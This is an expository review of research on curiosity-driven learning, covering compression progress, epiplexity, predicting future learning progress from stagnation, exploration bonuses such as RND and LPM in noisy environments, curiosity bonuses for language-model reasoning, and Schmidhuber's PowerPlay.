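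In Schmidhuber's π example, a learner that only looks for statistical patterns would never find the program that computes the digits. It gains information at first, as it becomes confident that each digit turns up a tenth of the time, and almost none after that. Schmidhuber treats it as fact that short runs of digits in π also occur as often as in a random sequence. The digits computed so far agree with this, but nobody has proved it.

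The π example shows a problem with using a narrow set of hypotheses more than a problem with information gain itself. A learner that used Solomonoff's prior, which includes every program, would have the program for π among its hypotheses from the start, and its information gain would reflect the growing evidence for that program. Nobody can compute those beliefs exactly, so a real learner has to search for programs, and compression progress can reward it when the search succeeds.

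Another difference, according to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, is that information gain usually ignores the length of the model. The calculation for the eleventh head ignored it too, because the saving of 0.111 bits left out the bits needed to tell a decoder that 11/12 had been replaced with 12/13. Laplace's rule avoids sending either number, because the decoder learns the bias too. It encodes eleven heads in log2 12, or 3.585, bits both before and after the learner has seen the eleventh. If the rule itself is the compressor, the eleventh head doesn't change it and so earns no reward. The agent earned its reward when it adopted the rule in place of one that treated every coin as fair.

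### What a limited observer can learn

Whether data count as noise or as structure can depend on how much computation the observer can afford. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this into a measure of information. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimises the two-part code length:

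|P| + E[ log2 1/P(X) ]

The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure such an observer can extract. The expected number of bits still needed to encode the data with P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an alternating sequence has little of either.

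A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret random seed into a much longer sequence, for example 256 bits into a million. An ideal Bayesian learner that knew the generator could identify the seed from the first few hundred bits, gain 256 bits of information and predict the rest perfectly. No practical observer could do that calculation. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has almost the greatest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist but have not proved it. The output looks random to any such observer, so an agent rewarded for compression progress would learn to ignore it, even though a short program containing the generator and the seed would reproduce it.

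Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They applied each of three rules to random rows of 64 cells for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the result of rule 15, so there was little structure to extract and little randomness left. They made no progress with rule 30, but kept improving slowly with rule 54, which produced by far the most epiplexity. All three rules are deterministic and can be specified in eight bits, but an agent that used these models as its compressor would have a lasting source of reward only in rule 54.

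Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by adding up the bits a neural network needs to encode each piece of training data when it arrives, then subtracting the bits the fully trained network needs for the same data. On a graph of the network's loss during training, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. This heuristic estimate is usually several times larger than a stricter one they also calculated, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

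The same subtraction gives the lifetime total of compression progress when the model's length is ignored. For the eleven heads, it is 3.585 bits on arrival minus 1.270 at the end, or 2.315 bits. Under Schmidhuber's formula, the agent would receive this amount as reward, while Finzi and colleagues would treat it as the length of the model the agent has acquired. If that length were subtracted from the reward, nothing would be left. The agent would then get no reward from routine training, and could get some only by finding a description shorter than its usual way of learning could provide.

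## Can an agent tell in advance what it will be able to compress?

An agent can calculate its compression progress only after it has learned from the data, but it has to choose what to learn from before then, so to choose well it needs to predict its progress. The colours of the red and blue boxes made that prediction possible, but most data come without such a label.

In Schmidhuber's earlier papers, data are interesting while the observer is making compression progress, which means learning to encode them in fewer bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber see the same weakness in this measure as in learning progress and information gain. Their 2026 paper instead defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps working on the data. This definition is useful only if the agent can estimate that progress from what it has seen so far.

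### Why progress is hard to predict

An agent can try to learn the forecast from experience, as the controller did with the boxes. One difficulty is that data stop bringing rewards once the compressor has mastered them, so a predictor trained on past rewards goes out of date. Collecting training examples is also slow, because the agent may need a whole training run to find out whether one set of data was worth studying. And if a neural network improves after training on thousands of mixed examples, it is very hard to tell which of them helped.

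The agent also can't just train on everything and see what works. That takes a lot of compute, and a model trained indiscriminately on its own output can get worse, which is called model collapse. Some language-model agents do learn to predict their own progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for a more general cue that requires no knowledge of the subject. They ask whether an agent's past progress on some data predicts its future progress on the same data.

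### Discoveries as drops in a curve

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. The time-bounded version, K^r(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As r increases, K^r(x) can only fall or stay the same. Its graph is the complexity-runtime profile of x, and each drop represents the discovery of a shorter program. For 1,000 digits of π, a program with very little time can only print stored digits, so the curve starts at about 3,322 bits. It drops to 500 bits once r is large enough for the 500-bit program that computes the digits to finish.

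Herrmann and Schmidhuber apply this to the agent's compressed history with the new data added at the end. The new data may be noise, which brings no savings. They may contain a pattern of their own, like the contents of a red box. Or they may help compress what the agent already has, as a table of planetary positions might help an agent that has recorded only falling apples. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the last case the most interesting.

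They use two-part codes to work out how common drops are. A model produces a drop only if it saves more bits than it takes up. For the 10,000 flips of the biased coin, a 13-bit model that gives the number of 1s leaves about 7,213 bits to record. Another 13-bit model, which lists the first 13 flips, leaves 9,987 bits and so saves nothing overall.

The size of a model can also measure effort. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) defines the Busy Beaver number BB(n) as the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. Up to a logarithmic error, a drop caused by an i-bit model appears in the complexity-runtime profile at about BB(i) steps. As *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains, the inverse of BB converts astronomical running times into numbers comparable to program lengths. An agent's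 effort can therefore be measured in bits. If it has reached t bits and its last drop came at m bits, its stagnation length is t − m.

### How likely is another drop?

Suppose a 100-bit record has a 60-bit description, consisting of a 30-bit model and 30 bits of patternless detail. The agent has since tried every model shorter than 40 bits without finding a shorter description, so its stagnation length is 10 bits. A better description would need a model of at least 40 bits and a total length below 60 bits. The remaining gap, which is the most the agent can still save, is therefore 20 bits.

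Herrmann and Schmidhuber take their counting rule from Vereshchagin and Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). About 2^(k−m) records have a shortest description of k bits that includes an m-bit model, because the other k − m bits can take any values. Therefore about 2^30 records, roughly a billion, have the description above and no better one. Records with a better description have fewer patternless bits to vary, so there are only about 2^21 of them, or two million, across all possible cases. The odds against another drop are about 512 to 1, and each further bit of fruitless effort halves the chance of one.

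This calculation assumes that all records of the same length are equally likely, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the Length prior. Their Algorithmic prior is Solomonoff's, which favours records with short programs and so offsets the greater number of poorly compressible ones. Under the Algorithmic prior, if a 40-bit model produces a further drop, every total from 40 to 59 bits is about equally likely. The average saving is then about 10 bits, compared with 2 bits under the Length prior.

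The formulas give the following values for a remaining gap of 20 bits, if the error terms are ignored:

| Stagnation length | Chance of another drop, Length prior | Chance, Algorithmic prior | Expected saving, Length prior | Expected saving, Algorithmic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5.9% | 54% | 0.12 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 10 bits | 0.19% | 3.6% | 0.004 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 20 bits | 0.0002% | 0.0036% | 0.000004 bits | 0.00036 bits |

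After a long stagnation, the Algorithmic prior makes another drop about 19 times as likely as the other prior does, one less than the gap in bits. The drop is also five times as large on average, so the expected progress is about 95 times as great (¼ × 19 × 20). With a gap of 1,000 bits, a drop would be 999 times as likely and the expected progress about 250,000 times as great. But under both priors the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the length of the stagnation, so even an optimistic agent should eventually give up. If another drop does come, it has about a one-half chance of coming within the next bit of effort and a seven-eighths chance of coming within the next three.

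The Speed prior, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, also penalises slow programs, halving a program's weight each time its running time doubles. In the example, reaching the next drop would require going from about BB(30) steps to at least BB(40), so the chance of another drop is practically zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that this is partly an artefact of the Busy Beaver scale, and that realistic running times would lead to a milder decline.

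### How exact are these numbers?

With the error term, the chance of another drop under the Length prior is

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

where n is the length of the original record. O(log n) stands for an error of at most some fixed multiple of log n, and the proof doesn't determine the multiple. For the 100-bit record, log n is about 6.6. If the multiple is 1, the true odds could be anything from 1 in 5 to 1 in 51,000. For a 10,000-bit record, the uncertainty is a factor of 10,000 in either direction. The exponential decline still wins in the end, but only when the stagnation length is much larger than the error term.

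The ratios of 19 and 95 are less secure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber obtain them by cancelling one prior's unknown error factors against the other's. They use one common factor for all possible further drops, but each drop could have its own, and the two priors weight the drops differently, so the factors may not cancel. The remaining gap can't exceed the length of the record, so the first ratio is never larger than an error the counting theorems might allow. The average drop of 2 bits under the Length prior is also questionable, because the proof requires every drop to be larger than a logarithmic margin, which is already more than 2 bits for a 100-bit record.

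It is still reasonable to expect more progress under the Algorithmic prior, because that prior favours compressible data by construction. But an agent shouldn't use 95 as a forecast.

Another difficulty is that the profile measures how long a program takes to run, but an agent also has to find the program. The pseudorandom generator from the previous section runs quickly, so the curve for its output drops almost at once to the length of the generator and its seed, but no practical agent would find that seed. Search time hardly matters on the Busy Beaver scale, because even trying every program of a given length takes little time compared with a short step along the scale. For a learner with a few hours or years of computing time, the search may account for nearly all the computation needed.

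### What happens with programs that can actually run

Because no physical machine could reach the running times in the theory, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems. Each system can perform any computation, given unlimited memory.

| System | Programs tested | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag systems | Sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13 symbols | about 120 million |
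| Rule 110 | Starting patterns of up to 25 cells | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Sequences of up to 11 instructions | about 2.3 billion |

A 2-Tag system repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end, depending on the first symbol removed. Each 2-Tag system started from "aaa". Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, run here on a row of 512 cells with its ends joined. Its program was the starting pattern, and its output was the first row to appear twice. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, but the experiment needed just seven because the programs received no input. Every program could run for up to 100,000 steps.

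Different programs often produced the same output, and some were shorter but slower than others. From these, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could plot the drops in code length for each output. They then weighted the outputs by each of the three priors in turn and calculated the average compression still to come after a given number of steps without progress.

In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and the average remaining saving shrank towards zero the longer progress had stalled. The Algorithmic prior again gave the highest expectations. The Speed prior gave much higher expectations than in the theory, because it penalizes ordinary running times only mildly. For Rule 110, its expectations were fairly close to those of the Algorithmic prior, since none of these programs finish very quickly.

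Stopping every program at 100,000 steps makes some decline unavoidable, but that limit can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version, Herrmann and Schmidhuber plot stagnation only up to 50 steps for 2-Tag systems, 1,000 for Brainfuck and 3,000 for Rule 110, and the decline is already visible in those ranges.

The small size of the programs is a more serious limitation. An 11-instruction program leaves little room for successively deeper discoveries, so these experiments can't show what happens with a model of millions of bits. They also measure stagnation in ordinary steps, and a few thousand of those may amount to much less than one bit of effort on the Busy Beaver scale. The experiments therefore support the direction of the theory's prediction but don't test its exponential rate.

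Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that the same curves describe neural networks, with effort measured in training steps, reasoning steps or model size. A real discovery would make the curve drop, whereas memorising the data would not. They assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the best possible curve, but don't test this on any neural network. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) proposed a neural measure of interesting computation, based on how well a model predicts its own future internal states, but this measure doesn't test whether past progress predicts future progress.

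### Recent progress or large progress?

According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, an agent should continue with whatever yielded a discovery most recently, all else being equal. Practical systems often rank tasks by the size of the latest improvement. Suppose one set of data gave an agent 500 bits long ago, and another gave it 30 bits just now. Under the theory, the agent should continue with the second, as long as 30 bits exceeds the logarithmic margin of error.

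The size of a past drop has little effect on these forecasts, and a larger drop may even lower them. Under the Algorithmic prior, the expected saving grows with the remaining gap. If two records have the same length and the agent has spent the same effort on each, the one with the larger drop has the smaller remaining gap, so its expected saving is smaller.

The two rules usually agree more than this example suggests. Most practical measures compare a learner's current performance with its performance a short time ago, so a large score implies recent progress. The rules conflict mainly when several tasks have all improved recently by different amounts. The experiments with small programs don't compare the rules in that situation.

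Under any rule, an agent must work on some data before it has a record of progress to consult. Stagnation length can help it decide when to stop, but not which of several untouched boxes to open. Stopping after a long stagnation will also make some agents quit too early. A learner that found the frequencies of the digits of π and then nothing else for a month would move on, even though a short program for the digits exists. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that such cases exist, since every permissible curve has some record that follows it, but these records are rare under their priors.

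One objection is that an agent should consider what the data are about. If it recognises a mathematical proof, it has good reason to expect structure even after a long wait. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using such knowledge means choosing a more specific prior. An agent might learn to expect an early plateau from noisy recordings and steady progress from proofs. This is a fair reply, but the agent still faces the original problem of learning which kinds of data will reward its effort, which is the kind of knowledge that the colour of the boxes provided.

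### Would natural data behave the same way?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in structured domains, not only the time since the last drop. Biology and the weather seem to offer new regularities at every level of detail, and solving one puzzle tends to reveal another. They call this scale-free emergence, and also mention the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, and Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. After a long series of discoveries about such a subject, a pause is weaker evidence that nothing remains to be found. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours data of this kind, so it is unclear how much longer the agent should wait.

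This dependence on the kind of data was more prominent in the first version of the paper. In *Position*, a preprint from January, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) presented the theory without experiments and with simpler formulas that left out the error terms. They warned that artificial data might bring some progress at first and then none, and called for environments with structure at many scales. The paper was accepted for the position track of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the conference's abstract still describes the result as "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects". The May abstract omits that warning and adds that experiments support the theory, although the text still says that the details depend on the prior. No published reply seems to have appeared so far, so these assumptions have had little outside criticism.

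## Do rewards for learning progress help artificial agents explore?

Engineers who build exploring agents usually add an exploration bonus to the external reward, and rarely try to forecast compression progress from a complexity-runtime profile. The bonus is an intrinsic reward, quick enough to compute at every step, multiplied by a weight the engineers choose. Some bonuses measure learning progress, while others measure only how unfamiliar or unpredictable an observation is. Progress rewards have done best in environments with noise that could trap an agent. In other environments, agents with bonuses that take less compute have often explored just as well or better.

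### How the bonuses work

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and its error can serve as a bonus reward. If the model had to predict every pixel, the agent would earn a reward for watching leaves blow in the wind. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues therefore had the model predict a smaller set of features, which they learned by training another network to infer the agent's action between two observations. These features tend to leave out the leaves, which the agent can't affect, but they tend to include a television if the agent holds the remote control.

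Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no forward model. The agent passes each observation through a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The second network's error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. This method takes little computation, but the error is hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is not a visit count and that the rate at which it shrinks depends on how the network learns. Bellemare and colleagues derive pseudo-counts from prediction gain, and these are closer to real counts.

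Other bonuses approximate information gain. VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) uses a neural network predictor that represents each weight as a bell curve over possible values instead of a single value. The agent updates the curves after an observation and receives the information gain as a reward. A simpler method trains several predictors and rewards the agent where they disagree. On a screen of static, they all learn to predict the same average grey, so their disagreement fades even though their errors stay large.

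Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner measured learning progress directly in 2007. Their robot divides its possible situations and actions into regions, with a separate predictor for each. The reward for acting in a region is the recent fall in that region's average error. Static produces no reward because the average error on it stays the same. But the earlier and later averages come from different observations, so the error can also fall because the robot has moved to an easier part of the region. Schmidhuber rules this out by testing the old and new compressors on the same history. Smaller regions reduce the problem but leave fewer observations in each.

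*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) proposed γ-Progress, a reward equal to the error of a slowly updated copy of the agent's world model minus the error of the current model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) implements this reward and keeps 99.95% of the copy at each update, so the copy lags about 2,000 updates behind the current model.

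Unlike Schmidhuber's full formula, these progress rewards use recent observations instead of the whole history, and they don't count the length of the predictor.

### A system that counts saved bits

*Compression Progress-Based Curiosity Drive for Developmental Learning* (Ngo, Schmidhuber and Ring, 2011) included both the history and the predictor's length, on a very small scale. The agent could study four functions that each took two binary digits and returned a single digit. The first always returned 1, the second copied one of its inputs, the third (XOR) returned 1 only when the inputs differed, and the fourth returned pseudorandom digits. At each step the agent picked a function, saw one example and trained a small neural network reserved for that function.

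The total code length of a function's record H under a network with weights W was

L(H, W) = C(H, W) + (λ/2) Σ w²

Here C is the length of the recorded examples when encoded with the network, and the second term approximates the length of the network itself. A weight of 2 adds four times as much to that term as a weight of 1. The agent compared L for the newly trained network with L for the best network so far, on the same record, and received the difference as its reward. If the new network was worse, the reward was zero and later networks were still compared with the best one. The agent therefore couldn't earn rewards by forgetting a function and relearning it.

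In the run that Ngo and colleagues describe, the agent spent most of its first 100 steps on the constant function and then worked on the copying function until about step 1,500. During that time it also tried XOR occasionally, with almost no progress. When its network began to learn XOR, the reward jumped and the agent switched to XOR. It never spent long on the pseudorandom digits.

The agent behaved as the theory predicts, but this was a typical run reported in a conference abstract without peer review. Retesting a network on the whole record takes almost no computation when there are only four possible inputs, which would not be true for an agent with a camera. The discovery of XOR also depended on the controller occasionally picking a function at random, which is not part of the theory. Without those random choices, the agent would have had little reason to keep returning to a function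 that had brought it almost no reward.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the television

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration bonuses. In this Atari game, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far. Bellemare and colleagues' agent reached 15 rooms in 50 million frames with a pseudo-count bonus, compared with two without it.

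Burda and colleagues got an average score of 8,152 with RND after about two billion frames. An average human player scores 4,753, and their agent without a bonus scored 2,497. With forward-model error as the bonus, the agent scored only 400. They saw this agent going back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had made the game repeat some actions at random, which made it impossible to predict at a doorway which room would come next. Moving between the rooms therefore kept producing prediction error, as watching a noisy television would. RND avoided this trap without measuring progress, because both rooms soon became familiar.

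In another paper from 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues deliberately put a television on a wall in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received an external reward for reaching the goal and forward-model error as a bonus. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after enough training.

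Novelty bonuses can fail in a similar way if the noise keeps producing unfamiliar pictures. Viteri and colleagues show that they can fail even with a small set of symbols. In their alarm machine example, an agent that inspects the machine at startup permanently loses the display of random symbols. For a pseudo-count bonus summed over any fixed lifetime of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection, because a working display offers more variety.

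### What happens when researchers add noise

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared a new progress reward, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), with several error and novelty bonuses. LPM uses a predictor of the next observation and an error model that forecasts how badly the predictor's previous version would have done. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE

where g(o, a) is the error model's forecast for observation o and action a, and MSE is the current predictor's mean squared error. Both errors are on a logarithmic scale, so halving the error earns about 0.69 at any level. If the errors follow a bell curve and a coder adjusts its width to match, halving the mean squared error also saves half a bit per number encoded. LPM is therefore close to compression progress on the latest observation, without the charge for the model's length.

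Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, information gain is at most a constant times an idealised version of this reward, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the bound shows only that a larger reward allows more information gain, not that it guarantees it. The proof also averages over many possible predictors, whereas the algorithm averages the past errors of a single predictor.

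The simplest experiment with LPM uses pictures of handwritten digits. A particular 0 always leads to the same 0, while a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, an earlier remedy that subtracts an estimate of the error due to noise, took about 400 steps. In the meantime, it gave the random transition a different reward, enough to draw an agent to it for a while. EDT, a novelty bonus based on distance from remembered observations, kept favouring the random transition.

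In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. It beat every other method in both conditions. Hou and colleagues write that LPM also did best without noise, but their graph shows EDT ahead there with about 1,276 places, while LPM's overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it reached about 1,269. LPM therefore reached about 165 more places with the noisy wall than without it. Static is unlikely to have helped, so differences of that size between methods may also be partly due to chance.

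The contrast is clearer in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and look at random numbers instead.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
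| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Another distance-based novelty bonus (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Forward-model error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, LPM came fifth of seven. With noise, it came first, while forward-model error fell from second place to last. The learned features did not protect against the noise because the agent could switch it on. LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement is less certain, since the gap is only six percentage points and its five runs varied by about 15.

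On Atari games, LPM came first in four of six comparisons. When an idle action showed random photographs, LPM's score in Space Invaders fell by 3.9%, while EME, the best method without the photographs, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the LPM agent began to score within 20 million steps, and RND needed at least 40 million. This is evidence of faster early exploration, but the test was much shorter than the two-billion-frame run in which RND scored 8,152.

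### World models without a noise source

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in agents based on DreamerV3, which learns a world model from experience and trains its controller on sequences that the model generates. The agents first explored without task rewards. Keller and colleagues then gave them a task and measured how much the world model helped. The tasks included controlling simulated bodies and playing Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

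The table gives the average gain over starting from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task. It covers nine combinations of tasks and world models.

| Bonus used during exploration | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Distance to remembered observations, with learned categories (Proto-RL) | 25.8% |
| Short-term novelty multiplied by long-term novelty (Never Give Up) | 23.8% |
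| Random network distillation | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% |
| A more elaborate ensemble measure (MAX) | 18.0% |
| Simple forward-model error | 17.7% |
| Forward-model error in specially learned features | 12.8% |
| Conditional information gain (CIG) | 10.7% |

The information-gain reward from *CIG* (2026) discounts what the agent would already have learned from earlier steps in an imagined sequence. If two rooms would resolve the same uncertainty, the second earns little reward. This is a sensible correction for an agent that plans ahead, and CIG was among the best methods for controlling simulated bodies. But it ranked below plain disagreement in the average above. The methods also differ in their networks and settings, so the correction may not be the reason.

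Never Give Up did particularly well in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice at the task, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the exploring agent had already spent five million steps in the game, so exploration saved steps only if the agent could use the same world model for more than one task. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, Never Give Up had scored nothing in 50 million steps of Montezuma's Revenge, though they used their own reimplementation.

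Keller and colleagues also tested γ-Progress, but none of the methods they single out as best in a particular setting rewards progress. In 2020, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that γ-Progress produced better world models than RND or disagreement. Their agent watched a three-dimensional scene in which simulated agents behaved in different ways, and Kim and colleagues wanted to stop it from attending to white noise. Keller and colleagues added no source of noise to their environments.

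This difference could explain much of the disagreement. If nothing in an environment is random and the predictor can eventually learn everything, its current error equals the total improvement still to come. An error-based bonus then rewards the agent for finding what it can still learn, while a progress reward depends on what it has just learned. With static, the current error doesn't predict future improvement. Many ordinary environments lie in between, and a novelty bonus that fades with familiarity is often good enough for them.

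Information gain has also beaten novelty in environments without a television. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared the two rewards in agents that stored their world model as a table, which was possible because their environments were small, and in Dreamer agents. Information gain led to more thorough exploration in both. The novelty reward was based on a simple count of visits, so this result doesn't conflict with the success of Never Give Up. But it does make it hard to rank the two kinds of reward in general.

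### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models face a similar problem when they learn to reason by reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model can soon settle on a few ways of answering and stop trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represented its meaning and sorted the lists into cells, but most answers fell into the same cells or neighbouring ones. So they rewarded the model for answers that it considered improbable:

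bonus = ω · min( |r| / κ, α · B )

B is the answer's code length per token (a word or part of a word) under the model that wrote it. The factor α scales this length, r is the reward for correctness, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r, so a strange wrong answer can't earn a positive reward. The weight ω shrinks during training.

The bonus is a form of surprise and does not measure improvement. Combined with the reward for correctness, it favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes most. A model with four billion parameters improved its average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6. On the AIME contests, which have 30 problems a year, the gain was 2.5 points, or less than one extra problem per attempt. The model's confidence also remained a better guide to which answers were correct.

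When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept ω high at first, then cut it abruptly. An error-based bonus needs such a schedule because a model can keep producing improbable answers after it has stopped learning from them. A progress reward should shrink without a schedule, but Dai and colleagues didn't test one.

Other recent bonuses for language models also reward variety. *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between numerical representations of sentences, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own representations to encourage diverse answers. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds its bonus only after comparing the answers on correctness, so that the bonus can't distort the comparison. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) tested an RND bonus from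 this line of work on coding tasks, and the bonus did worse than ordinary training. So a bonus that worked well in an Atari game won't necessarily help a language model, which can make its text unusual in many ways unrelated to solving the problem.

### Why progress is slow and noisy to measure

An error-based bonus needs one predictor and one observation. A progress reward also needs an earlier predictor, or a record of how well it predicted, and enough learning since then to make a detectable difference. These requirements, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe for whole training runs, also matter for single updates.

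Suppose a short period of training lowers the average error in a corridor from 1.00 to 0.99, and individual errors typically vary by 0.2 around the average. If the agent compares one set of observations from before training with a separate set from after, it needs about 3,200 in each set for the improvement to be twice the standard error of the difference. With only 100 in each, the standard error is nearly three times the improvement, so the agent will often miss real progress or record progress that didn't happen. The region-based method of Oudeyer and colleagues has this difficulty.

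Testing both predictors on the same observation removes much of the noise, because an unusually difficult frame is difficult for both. γ-Progress does this, but it requires running two networks. LPM instead compares a forecast of the average error with the actual error on a single frame. Its reward for static therefore averages about zero but can be positive or negative on any one frame, and the controller has to average out this variation over many frames.

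The gap between the old and new predictors also involves a trade-off: if it is too short, the improvement may be too small to detect, and if it is too long, the agent keeps earning a reward after it has stopped learning. With a copy that lags 2,000 updates behind, a sudden discovery continues to bring a reward for roughly that many updates, even if the agent learns nothing more. γ-Progress has another problem in the Dreamer agents, because their controller trains on imagined sequences. The reward measures improvement at predicting what the world model imagines, so it is only as informative as the world model is accurate.

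*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for improvements in predictive compression and penalizing it for using resources, with limits on sensing, acting and computing. Such an agent would have a reason to stop studying something when further progress required too many resources. Its designer would still have to decide how much computing time a saved bit is worth, and measure the saved bits reliably.

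## Can an agent invent its own problems and keep learning from them?

The agents in the previous section explored games and mazes that other people had built, and an agent eventually learns all it can from any fixed environment. An agent that could write its own exercises would avoid this limit as long as it kept writing ones it could learn from. Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a method for this in *POWERPLAY*. He calls it a greedy but feasible version of his theory of creativity, because it takes the easiest improvement it can find instead of planning to maximize progress over a lifetime.

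### How PowerPlay works

PowerPlay keeps a solver, which can be a program or a neural network, and a list of the tasks the solver can already do. It searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time, and accepts the pair only if three conditions hold:

1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can do it.
3. The changed solver can still do every task on the list.

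The new task then joins the list, the changed solver replaces the old one, and the search starts again. A task can be anything with a computable test of success, such as moving a robot arm to a target without hitting an obstacle.

Each candidate is a program that has to invent a task, change the solver and show that all three conditions hold within a time limit. In one version, a candidate of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of the current limit, and the limit doubles when every candidate has failed. At a limit of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit candidate can run for 128 steps and a 10-bit candidate for only one. PowerPlay accepts the first candidate that succeeds, so simple tasks tend to come first. An early task might be to copy a pattern from input to output. Once the solver can copy any pattern, copying no longer counts as new, and the search has to move on to something harder.

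Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and its solution together can be much quicker than searching for a solution to a given task, because the search can pick a task whose solution is easy to find.

A task can also include limits on time and memory. If the old solver needed 80 steps for something, doing it in 50 counts as a new task. The designer can set a minimum saving, so that PowerPlay doesn't collect an endless series of tiny ones. A second variant measures these savings directly. Its cost function can combine the solver's length with its running time on each task, minus a credit for each task solved. PowerPlay accepts a change if

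Cost(old solver, all tasks) − Cost(new solver, all tasks) > ε

where ε is the minimum saving and "all tasks" includes the new one. The formula has the same form as compression progress, since it compares an old and a new version on the same record, but the record now consists of tasks instead of observations. This variant allows the solver to forget a task if the total cost still falls.

### What rechecking costs

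Checking the third condition could take a lot of computing time. With 1,000 tasks on the list, a naive search would run up to 1,000 tests for a single candidate, and most candidates fail. PowerPlay can avoid much of this by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a candidate changes one weight in a neural network, only the tasks that use that weight need retesting. Testing time also counts towards a candidate's limit, so the search favours changes that affect few old tasks. Schmidhuber expects the solver to divide itself into fairly independent parts as a result.

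In a noisy or changing environment, the same actions may succeed once and fail the next time. The strict version of PowerPlay therefore replays the recorded inputs of an old task and checks that the new solver still produces the recorded actions. It doesn't count finishing sooner in the real world as an improvement, because that might have been luck.

A solver with independent parts could learn trivial tasks forever by using a fresh part for each one. Schmidhuber expects this to stop when storage runs out, because new tasks must then share code with old ones, and he thinks sharing will often be easier long before that. This is plausible, but he calls for experiments to test it. Sharing code also doesn't make a task worth learning. Memorising an arbitrary label for an arbitrary picture counts as a new skill in PowerPlay, but it would earn no reward under compression progress once the compressor's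 length was included.

### Sixty-seven new skills in eight hours

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) began with a small neural network that labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. Each candidate program either tried to simplify the network by shrinking its weights, or picked a point and set the task of reversing the network's current label for it. The boundary between the two labels was roughly straight at first and became more crooked as points accumulated. The tasks got harder, as the theory predicts, but the labels were arbitrary, so there was nothing about the square for the network to learn.

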